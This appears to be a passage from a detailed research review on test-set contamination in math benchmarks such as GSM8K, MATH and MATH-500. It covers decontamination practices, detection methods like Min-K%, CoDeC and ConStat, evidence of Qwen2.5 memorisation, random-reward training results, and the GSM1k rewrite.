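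They then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. In the Olmo 3 data, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items (0.4 × 0.001). They mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 items and made ten passes over the data. The table shows percent accuracy on the other 125 problems, which had no duplicates in the set.

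| Model | Clean training | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The gain of 10 to 11 points is large, but the dose of duplicates was less natural than the term "natural rate" suggests. The rate comes from beginners' coding exercises, which are bound to have many equivalents, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The duplicates also made up 5% of the fine-tuning set, because all 125 problems had them at once. For Olmo 3, the contaminated and clean versions were level after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version got worse.

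The effect also varied between tests. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on problems without duplicates by about 7 points.

All of this evidence comes from code and puzzles, so applying it to GSM8K and MATH is an inference. It seems reasonable for GSM8K, whose problems need only a few steps of arithmetic and so must have many equivalents. Developers also deliberately produce variations on its training problems. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, Xwin-Math's 960,000 synthetic GSM8K-style problems would include 384 duplicates of each test problem, but nobody has checked this. The inference is weaker for the hardest MATH problems, because easier CodeForces problems in the Olmo 3 data were more likely to have duplicates than harder ones, and the same may be true of competition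 mathematics.

### The same problem with new numbers

Developers disagree about whether a filter should remove a training problem that differs from a test problem only in its numbers. The Qwen2.5-Math team removes such problems when its filter catches them, even from MATH's official training set. The team found that "a significant proportion" of the problems in that set had close counterparts in test sets. In one example, Krista puts 1 cent in her bank on a Sunday and doubles her deposit each day. The training problem asks on what day her total first passes $2 (answer: Sunday), and the test problem asks the same for $5 (answer: Monday).

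The Qwen2.5-Math filter catches this pair because nearly all the wording is the same. It would let through the reworded version of Janet's ducks, even though that is the same problem with the same answer. It would also let through a new story with new numbers, like the tulip bulbs and the bread rolls. Because the filter compares wording, a developer can end up deleting legitimate practice problems while keeping a reworded test problem.

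Removing Krista's $2 problem guards against the memorised procedures that worried Yang and colleagues. But Hendrycks and colleagues put that problem in the training set for models to practise on. More generally, Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that if developers can train models on every common kind of task, it may not matter much in practice whether the models could manage without that training.

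Their own experiments gave mixed results on whether gains carry over to related tests. Training Olmo 3 on MuSR duplicates left its score on another set of detective stories unchanged, which suggests that it had learned something specific to MuSR. This is weak evidence, because the model was close to guessing on the second set. But training it on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning by this criterion.

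A single decontamination rule is therefore unlikely to suit every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve problems like those in MATH needn't object to training on MATH problems with the numbers changed. Such training matters more in a comparison with GPT-4, because one model may have had far more of it than the other.

### Cleaning the test instead

Some developers leave the training data unchanged, remove the affected problems from the test, and compare the model's scores on the full and reduced tests. If the scores are close, they conclude that contamination had little effect. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM found mostly small differences, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4. Qwen2's developers also found consistent results after removing every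 test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data.

Problems counted as "clean" in these comparisons may have reworded copies in the training data that the filter missed. The MuSR results suggest that the comparisons can also fail when contamination raises scores on clean and contaminated problems alike. Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR problems with duplicates in its training data and about as much on those without. Comparing the two groups would have shown no effect of contamination, even though both scores had risen.

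Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe a more thorough version of the test for a small language model from Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker. They compare each test problem with the pretraining data by its 5-grams, giving rarer ones more weight, and calculate

score = 0.75 × (overlap of the questions) + 0.25 × (overlap of the answers).

They count a problem as contaminated if the score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap is at least 0.5, and check borderline cases by hand. For the fine-tuning data, they retrieve pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A language model reviews each pair, and then a person does. They exclude problems that are related to a test item but independently written.

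On GSM8K, the model's score fell from 78.6% to 76.9% when they left out the contaminated problems. They don't say how many problems they removed, but the minimum can be calculated from the drop in score. If *c* is the share of the test they removed and *m* is the model's score on that share, then *c*(*m* − 76.9%) = 1.7 points. Since *m* can't exceed 100%, *c* must be at least 7.4%, or nearly 100 of the 1,319 problems. Leaks may not account for the whole drop, because the removed problems may have been easier.

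### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed what developers disclosed about decontamination for nine major releases, from GPT-3 to models of late 2025. Every method the developers named compares strings of text, using n-grams with n between 10 and 20. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't describe it. For other recent releases, developers either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

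Among developers of open-weight models in 2025, DeepSeek-R1's reported a 10-gram filter, and Olmo 3's reported a 13-gram search with further checks on the matches. Olmo 3's developers also published the data, so outsiders could test the result. Xpeng's 2026 account gives more detail about its method than either Qwen or DeepSeek gave for their math models in 2024, but it covers only one small model and reports nothing for MATH.

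The statement "we decontaminated our data" rules out almost none of the results described here. A developer could say it after running a 13-gram search on only the pretraining data, and still have fine-tuned the model on thousands of reworded test problems. We need to know the method and its threshold, which tests the developers checked, and whether they checked the data from every stage of training. The ZebraLogic leak shows how much checking every stage can matter.

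The number of items removed is just as important, but Shao and colleagues and the Qwen2.5-Math team don't report it. For Skywork-Math, Zeng and colleagues report removing about 6,000 items that matched the MATH test set. A count of zero would be hard to interpret by itself, since it could mean that the data was clean or that the filter couldn't recognise the copies. A developer could find out which by planting some reworded test problems in a sample of the data and reporting how many the filter finds.

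Publishing training data can make a developer look worse. We know about the ZebraLogic leak only because the Olmo team published its data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. The developers of most models said to beat GPT-4 keep their data private, so outsiders can't inspect it in the same way.

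## How can outsiders tell whether a model has seen the test?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model has seen a test, but none of their methods can show that it hasn't. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight math models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model could complete more than half of the problems in MATH-500 word for word when given the first 60% of each, which is very hard to explain unless it had trained on them. Such clear results are rare. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three leading methods on models with known training data in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were right.

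Searching the training data would be better than testing the model, but few developers publish that data. The table lists five methods that need only the model. Three of them use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but Xu and colleagues point out that developers of closed models typically don't reveal them. An outsider can therefore examine an open model much more closely than GPT-4.

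| Test | What it compares | Needs token probabilities? | What a clear positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Min-K%) | The probability of the test's text and of other text | Yes | The model has seen this text or text much like it |
| Order test | The test's published order and shuffled orders | Yes | The model trained on a copy of the test file |
| N-gram prediction | The model's continuation of a problem and the real one | No | The model trained on that problem in that wording |
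| ConStat | Scores on the test and on a reference test | No | The score overstates the model's wider ability |
| CoDeC | Predictions with and without another test problem in front | Yes | The model trained on the test or on similar material |

### Likelihood

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the average log-likelihood is

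(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ₜ₋₁).

The loss is the average log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Training on a text makes its tokens more likely, so a high likelihood can be a sign of exposure. But any competent model assigns a high likelihood to predictable text, and grade-school word problems contain a lot of it.

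Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to correct for this by ignoring the easy tokens. As Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, text from the training data should seldom contain tokens that the model considers very unlikely. If *E* is the set of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

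Min-K% = (1/|*E*|) · Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in *E*.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.37 to every token in one ten-token text. In another ten-token text, it assigns 0.9 to eight tokens and 0.01 to the other two. Both texts have an average log-likelihood of about −1.0. But with *k* = 20, the score averages only the two least likely tokens, so the first text scores −1.0 and the second −4.6. The first is therefore more likely to have been in the training data.

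In practice the correction helps only a little. Zawalski and colleagues compared several methods on 13 models whose training data is public. They measured AUC, the chance that a method scores a dataset the model trained on higher than one it hasn't seen. Guessing would get 50%, while plain loss reached 75.7% and Min-K% 78.5%. Individual texts are harder to classify than whole datasets. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, which reviews 50 papers and adds some experiments, found that methods of this kind can do no better than guessing on pretraining data.

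Weak evidence about single problems can add up over a whole test. Suppose exposure shifts each problem's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect on one problem. The difference between the averages of two groups of *n* problems has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. When *n* is 1,000, that is 0.045, so the shift is more than two standard errors. A method called LLM Dataset Inference uses this approach, combining several likelihood scores and checking whether they are higher for the suspect problems than for problems the model can't have seen.

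The method depends on the two groups being alike in every other respect. Zarzecki and colleagues tried it on three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose training it on GSM8K's training set. It correctly flagged that set and cleared GSM8K's test set. But it also flagged the training sets of MMLU and DROP (a reading test), and OLMo 2 had not been trained on either. A benchmark's training and test sets can differ slightly in difficulty or style, and such a difference can cause a false flag. Since the method flagged every training set and cleared every test set, its success on GSM8K may have been luck.

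Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger score gaps, so likelihood is some evidence of inflated scores. But outsiders can't use it to tell which problems leaked, or whether any did.

### The order of the problems

A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learned the order of its problems. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this to detect contamination. According to Zawalski and colleagues' summary, the method compares the model's loss on the problems in their published order with its loss on them in random orders.

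The statistics are simple. An auditor joins the problems in the published order, measures the likelihood of the whole text, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles are at least as likely as the published order, then

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*).

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. Because the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file would produce this result by chance only once in a hundred times. Every version contains the same problems, so how easy or familiar they are doesn't affect the comparison. The order test is therefore much less likely to raise a false alarm than a likelihood score.

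The test works only if the problems are in an arbitrary order. If a file groups them by subject, as a copy of MATH might, even a model that never saw the file could assign that order a higher probability, because one geometry problem helps to predict the next. The test also misses a leak if the model saw the problems one at a time or in a different order, as it would in forum posts or a shuffled fine-tuning set. A positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the file, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it didn't. Neither result measures how much a leak raised the score.

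### Completing the problem

Xu and colleagues' n-gram test checks more directly for memorised wording. It joins each problem to its solution and tests the model on five runs of tokens from the combined text. The n-gram accuracy is the share of runs, across all problems, that the model predicts exactly. The test showed that Qwen-1.8B could complete some MATH and GSM8K problems.

Some runs are easy to guess. A model that gets 38% of five-token runs right would, if its successes were independent, get all five right for about 0.8% of problems without having memorised any. The result therefore needs a comparison. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three reworded versions of each benchmark, and calculated how far accuracy fell:

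δ = (accuracy on original − accuracy on rewordings) / accuracy on original.

In their example, a model's n-gram accuracy is 38.47% on the original training set and 21.52% on the reworded one, so δ, the relative drop, is 44%. They then subtract the test set's δ from the training set's. This should cancel the effect of any general awkwardness in GPT-3.5's wording, and a large positive result suggests that the model has learned the training set better than the test set. They also run the comparison using perplexity on the solutions instead of n-gram accuracy.

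To check the method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,000 problems and compared δ on these with δ on 1,000 others. The difference was close to zero before the training and clearly positive afterwards. They then tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH. The Llama models scored near zero, while two Chinese families, Aquila2 and InternLM-2, scored high, which matched what their developers had disclosed about their training data. Xu and colleagues concluded that about half of the models may have been trained on the official training sets, which is allowed but often undisclosed.

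The same study includes a known leak that the n-gram test missed. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set. GSM8K's solutions mark the final answer with four hash signs, but the model kept writing "The answer is" instead, probably because its training data used a different format. An exact-match test counts this as a failure. The difference in δ flagged the Aquila2 family, but only as models that had learned the training set better than the test set. A difference near zero would not have ruled out a leak either, since it could mean that both sets leaked equally or that neither did.

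### Comparing scores

Dekoninck and colleagues' *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination by its effect, an artificially high score that doesn't generalise, rather than by what was in the training data. According to *LastingBench* (2025), a paper on protecting benchmarks from leaks, ConStat compares a model's performance on the main benchmark and on a reference benchmark. Results from other models show what relationship to expect between the two.

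In outline, an auditor uses the other models to fit a curve *f* that predicts a score on the main test from a score on the reference test. If the suspect model scores *s* on the main test and *r* on the reference test, its estimated inflation is

*s* − *f*(*r*).

If models that score 60% on the reference test usually score about 65% on GSM8K, then a model that scores 60% on the reference test and 78% on GSM8K has a GSM8K score that is inflated by an estimated 13 points. Resampling the problems gives a margin of error for this estimate.

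ConStat estimates how much a model's score is inflated, which matters most in judging a claim to beat GPT-4. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Training on reworded questions doesn't defeat it, because it doesn't look for matching text. But it depends on the reference test being a fair comparison and on the other models being reasonably uncontaminated. If most of them had seen GSM8K, their inflated scores would set the baseline. We also can't tell from a high estimate whether the model saw the test or just trained on many similar problems.

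### When an example doesn't help

CoDeC, which Zawalski and colleagues developed at the chipmaker Nvidia, measures how a model reacts to an example. It has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average log-likelihood on a problem *x*.
2. Put another problem from the same benchmark in front of *x* and measure it again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ(*x*).
4. Repeat for every problem, and report the percentage for which Δ(*x*) is negative.

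If a model hasn't seen GSM8K, showing it one problem from the benchmark should help it predict another, because the example shows what such problems look like. When Zawalski and colleagues put a problem about ticket prices before one about the number of pupils in a class, Pythia, an older open model, assigned a higher probability to most of the second problem's tokens. A model that has memorised the benchmark learns little from the example, which can even interfere with its recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% on this test as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as ambiguous.

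CoDeC had a nearly perfect AUC of 99.9% on their 13 models, but the comparison was easy. The training datasets were mostly things like Wikipedia, computer code and web pages, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, newly digitised books and a meeting transcript. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared texts from the same source, CoDeC gave nearly identical scores to those that Pythia had trained on and those it hadn't. Similarly, Zawalski and colleagues' own experiments showed that after a model had trained on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had never seen.

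CoDeC therefore mainly detects exposure to a type of material. This helps find reworded copies, which raised the scores in Zawalski and colleagues' tests. But a high score can't distinguish a leaked test from the practice problems that developers may use.

The method works on a small Qwen2.5 model but fails on the largest. Qwen2.5's developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training set and removed problems that overlapped heavily with the test set. The method correctly gives the 1.5-billion-parameter chat version a high score on the training set (100%) and a low one on the test set (27%). Larger versions score much lower on the same training set: 68% for the 7-billion-parameter base model, 70% for the 14-billion and 45% for the 72-billion. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorised patterns, which may be true, but an auditor using their thresholds would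 find no evidence that the largest model had trained on this data.

In October 2026, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* used CoDeC to audit the four small models in its experiments, with Pythia for comparison. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.9 | 51.2 |
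| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 78.1 | 70.8 |

By CoDeC's thresholds, Falcon3's result is ambiguous and the other models show no evidence of contamination. The argument that these models are contaminated depends on comparing them with Pythia, whose training data is older than both benchmarks. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing models, preferably ones of similar size and design, but Pythia is smaller and one to two years older than the rest, and it was probably trained on far less mathematics of any kind.

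The audit may also have mostly covered problems that developers are allowed to train on. The study's GSM8K collection has 7,043 problems and the official test set has 1,319, so at least 5,724 must come from the training set. At least about half of its MATH problems must also come from that benchmark's training set. If the audit sampled from these collections, the scores are evidence that the models were trained on problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, but only weak evidence that the tests had leaked.

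### The missing 40% of MATH-500

Wu and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5 is far more convincing, because it tests whether a model can complete a problem in its exact wording, which a model that hadn't seen the problem could hardly ever do. They gave each model the first part of a problem and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact original wording, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that one.

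The next table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

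When given part of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math, released in September 2024, could complete the text of six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME but none from the 2025 AIME. The two exams are similar in style, so it is hard to attribute the result to skill at guessing how competition problems end. Even with only 40% of the text, the model completed 39.2% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 0.6% for Llama.

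The completion test is less reliable when the model sees too much of each problem. Given the first 80%, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math completed five of the AIME 2025 problems, which it can't have trained on. Many competition problems end with a stock request, so the last few words are often easy to guess. When the models saw only 60%, correct guesses of this kind were rare.

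Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer to the original problem. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. A right answer doesn't prove that a model had memorised the answer as well as the question, because a model that can restore the missing text can then solve the problem in the ordinary way.

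The contamination probably came from web pages and code repositories that include the problems with their solutions. Evidently many MATH-500 problems got past the Qwen2.5-Math team's 13-gram filter, either in data it didn't cover or in a form it didn't match. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

We can't tell from this how much the leak raised Qwen's MATH score. If 55% of the problems leaked, and the model solves 90% of those but would have solved 70% without the leak, the leak added 11 points. If it would have solved 85% of them anyway, the leak added less than 3. Qwen2.5-Math is clearly a capable model, and it did better than Llama on newly generated arithmetic.

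### Learning from random rewards

The leak affected research as well as leaderboards. In 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics with very little correct feedback, and many of them tested this on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. One of them, *Spurious Rewards* by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that Qwen2.5-Math improved a good deal even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

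Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program that gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose noticeably, as it did when the program rewarded a common wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

Part of the gain came from an artificially low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that hadn't learned to use a chat template, so applying the official one lowered its score substantially. Reinforcement learning then taught it to handle the format, and much of the gain only brought it back to the score it could reach without a template. The chat version of the model, which had already learned the format, gained very little.

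To find out whether the rest came from memory, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate problems that no model had seen. It builds random arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the models on 700 expressions of five or ten steps and tested them on 300 others.

The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would rarely earn a reward for an exact match. They therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers *a* and the correct value is *b*, the reward is

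*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 50 earns 0.25.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. The model improved slightly on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the format, but this improvement faded on ten-step problems. When they reversed the rewards, so that better answers received lower rewards, performance collapsed.

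### Why would random rewards help at all?

Wu and colleagues begin their explanation with the training method, GRPO. It makes the tokens in better-rewarded answers more likely and those in the others less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a token's probability, for example changes of more than 20%.

If the rewards are random, the updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance because once the probability has moved by more than 20%, the average update moves it back towards its old value. A token that starts at 50% reaches these limits at 40% and 60%. A token that starts at 85% reaches the lower limit at 68% but can never reach the upper one, which would be 102%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already confident about.

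Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen is confident on MATH-500 because it has memorised the answers, and that the training brings them out. They also found that its solutions changed less under random rewards (a text similarity of 0.60 between solutions before and after training) than under correct ones (0.56), which fits the idea that random rewards bring out existing answers.

However, a model can also be confident because it is good at a problem, and clipping would work the same way in that case. The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't quite rule this out, although they say it does, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. On ten-step arithmetic, the model typically gives its chosen tokens a probability of around 50%, so clipping would have little confidence to strengthen even if nothing had leaked. A better control would be new competition problems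 that Qwen solves as confidently as it solves MATH-500.

Rulin Shao and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that the training brings out a useful habit Qwen2.5-Math already had from pretraining. The model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even when nothing runs the code. If this habit leads to better answers, any training that makes it more frequent will raise the score, whatever the rewards. Llama would gain nothing because it doesn't have the habit.

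Later work hasn't settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. The researchers believe contamination didn't affect their experiments, because their training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since a list of named datasets wouldn't reveal copies of the same problems on ordinary web pages.

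*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) agrees with Wu and colleagues. It traces the gains to particular layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The same change would occur if the model had learned the format or started using code more often, so the study assumes part of what it tries to show.

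The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500 is very strong. Memorisation may also explain the gains from training with random rewards, but this is less certain, and several causes may have contributed. Either way, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that a new training method teaches mathematics. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on uncontaminated problems and on several families of models.

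### False alarms and missed leaks

A model can sometimes fill in a missing part of a test question without having seen the question before. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one word in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply it. GPT-4o got 62.1% exactly right. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of almost zero, but a model can often guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. When they hid a wrong answer option, which is much harder to guess, GPT-4o reproduced it exactly only 15.6% of the time. Their headline finding, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, combines the two tests and is probably much too high.

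A model's later training can also cause a false alarm. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gets a CoDeC score above 99% on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues traced this to heavy training for chat and reasoning, which left the model bad at predicting ordinary text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, notes that likelihood methods can need recalibrating for each model family.

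Missed leaks are just as common. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on the training set of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, and LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect it in any of them. Of the three OLMo 2 models, CoDeC flagged GSM8K's training set for only the smallest, but flagged the unseen test set for two. Across GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, the three methods got between 9 and 13 of 18 verdicts right, while always answering "not contaminated" would have got 15 right.

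Benchmarks are also small, which is a problem for methods that need a comparison set of unseen problems. One such method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, trains a model to write that set. When the model had about 2,000 texts to learn from, its imitations were so easy to tell from the originals that the differences hid any sign that the tested model had seen the originals. Training on nearly the full datasets raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32. GSM8K's test set was too small to run the method.

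Leaks from pretraining are especially hard to detect. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), a TU Wien thesis, tested several techniques on mathematics problems that had or hadn't appeared in pretraining data. None reliably told the two groups apart, and combining them barely helped. The thesis suggests that incidental leaks leave a fainter trace than the fine-tuning researchers often use to validate detection methods. It also found that contamination brought only modest gains at some levels of difficulty and was unlikely to be the main reason for models' recent progress in mathematics.

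Further training can weaken the evidence of contamination without removing its effect on scores, as in the experiment where leaked GSM8K problems raised scores again after fine-tuning. If a model saw only reworded copies of the test, methods that look for exact wording can detect little. CoDeC and ConStat can still flag the model, but they can't easily distinguish training on reworded test problems from ordinary math practice.

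A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues found that LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training set in two of three recent model families, but not in Gemma 3. They inferred that Google probably hadn't trained Gemma 3 on that data. The model's low CoDeC scores support this inference, but it is tentative because both methods had missed known training data in other models.

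Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (2026). They found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training, according to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

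## Do scores hold on rewritten versions of GSM8K and MATH?

GPT-4 and other leading models do about as well on new problems in the style of GSM8K as on GSM8K itself, but several smaller open-weight models score 3 to 8 points lower. When only minor details of MATH problems change, such as the numbers, most recent models lose between 0 and about 7 points. They lose far more when the edits rule out the original solution method, but those edits also make the problems harder. A lower score on rewritten problems can therefore have several causes, and researchers disagree about how much of the drop comes from memorised test material.

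### A second GSM8K

The most careful rewrite of GSM8K is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he has to sell them for $44 each.

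Reviewers checked each problem, and another person then solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. Of the original 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. Because language models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also dropped problems until the answers in the two sets were of similar size. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem in the final set.

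Scale AI released only 50 sample problems to keep the rest out of training data, according to *Math*, its leaderboard page. Testing closed models still meant sending the problems to their developers' servers, so the team held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked that way.

The comparison works only if GSM1k is as hard as GSM8K, and the team checked this in three ways. They showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. People succeeded in 21.8% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With 14 people, that difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so the check could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also scored about the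 same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because neither could solve more than about 6% of either set.

The results for mid-range models are more convincing evidence that GSM1k is not much harder than GSM8K, because these models scored about the same on both. Llama 2 70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and 54.4% on GSM1k, and GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% and 75.0%.

### Which models lost points?

The largest score gap fell from 13 points in the first version of the paper to 8 in the version that Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The table shows how some of the gaps changed. All scores are percentages and come from a prompt whose worked examples are not from GSM8K.

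| Model | Gap, first version | GSM8K, later version | GSM1k, later version | Gap, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.8 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 10.8 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 6.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 6.1 | 42.6 | 36.8 | 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 7.6 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 4.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 6.5 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 3.5 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 5.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 4.2 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 0.8 |
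| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 | −1.3 |

Part of the change comes from the problem set, which had 1,250 problems in the first version and 1,205 in the later one. But this can't be the whole explanation. Math-Shepherd, the model with the largest gap, solved 64.5% of the first set. Even if it had failed all 45 missing problems, removing them would have raised its score only to 66.9%, but it rose to 74.6%. Its score on GSM8K also rose, from 78.2% to 82.0%, although GSM8K hadn't changed. The team must therefore have run at least some of the models differently the second time.

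For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used the standard prompt, which contains five problems from GSM8K's training set. The gap was 8 points for Yi-6B-Chat, and 6.0 and 6.4 points for Xwin-Math's 7B and 13B models. They concluded that the Phi and Mistral families were overfit at nearly every size, meaning that their GSM8K scores overstated how well they handle such problems in general. They found the same pattern to a lesser extent in Xwin, Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama, and hardly at all in GPT, Claude and Gemini.

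The later numbers don't quite fit this ranking. The two Xwin gaps are larger than those of any model that Mistral itself released. The case against Mistral also depends on the prompt. In the first version, Mixtral-8x22B had a gap of 9.2 points with the standard prompt and 1.9 with the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems in the prompt bring out memorised solutions. That is possible, but their results also varied a good deal depending on which GSM8K examples they used.

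DeepSeekMath's gap matters more for the comparison with GPT-4 because its developers had described it as approaching GPT-4's level. The model scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, probably because the grading program couldn't read most of its answers. The more informative scores in the table put it 16 points behind GPT-4 on GSM8K and 23 points behind on GSM1k. Its 76.0% on GSM8K is well below the 88.2% its developers reported, so the program may have rejected some right answers here too.

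Chance can explain the smaller gaps. If a model solves a share *p* of both sets, the standard error of its gap is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/1319 + 1/1205)),

or between 1.7 and 2.0 points for a score of 50% to 75%. DeepSeekMath's gap is 3.7 standard errors and Xwin-Math-7B's only 1.7. The paper gives a *p*-value for each gap and calls these two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test. For Xwin-Math-7B, the correct two-tailed figure is about 0.09 instead of 0.046.

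The largest Xwin model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, had a gap of 0.5 points. This is limited evidence about the model that Li and colleagues compared with GPT-4 on MATH, which may be a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested version 1.0 of Xwin-Math, whose 7B model scored 53.0% on GSM8K, while the 7B model in Li and colleagues' paper scored 82.6%.

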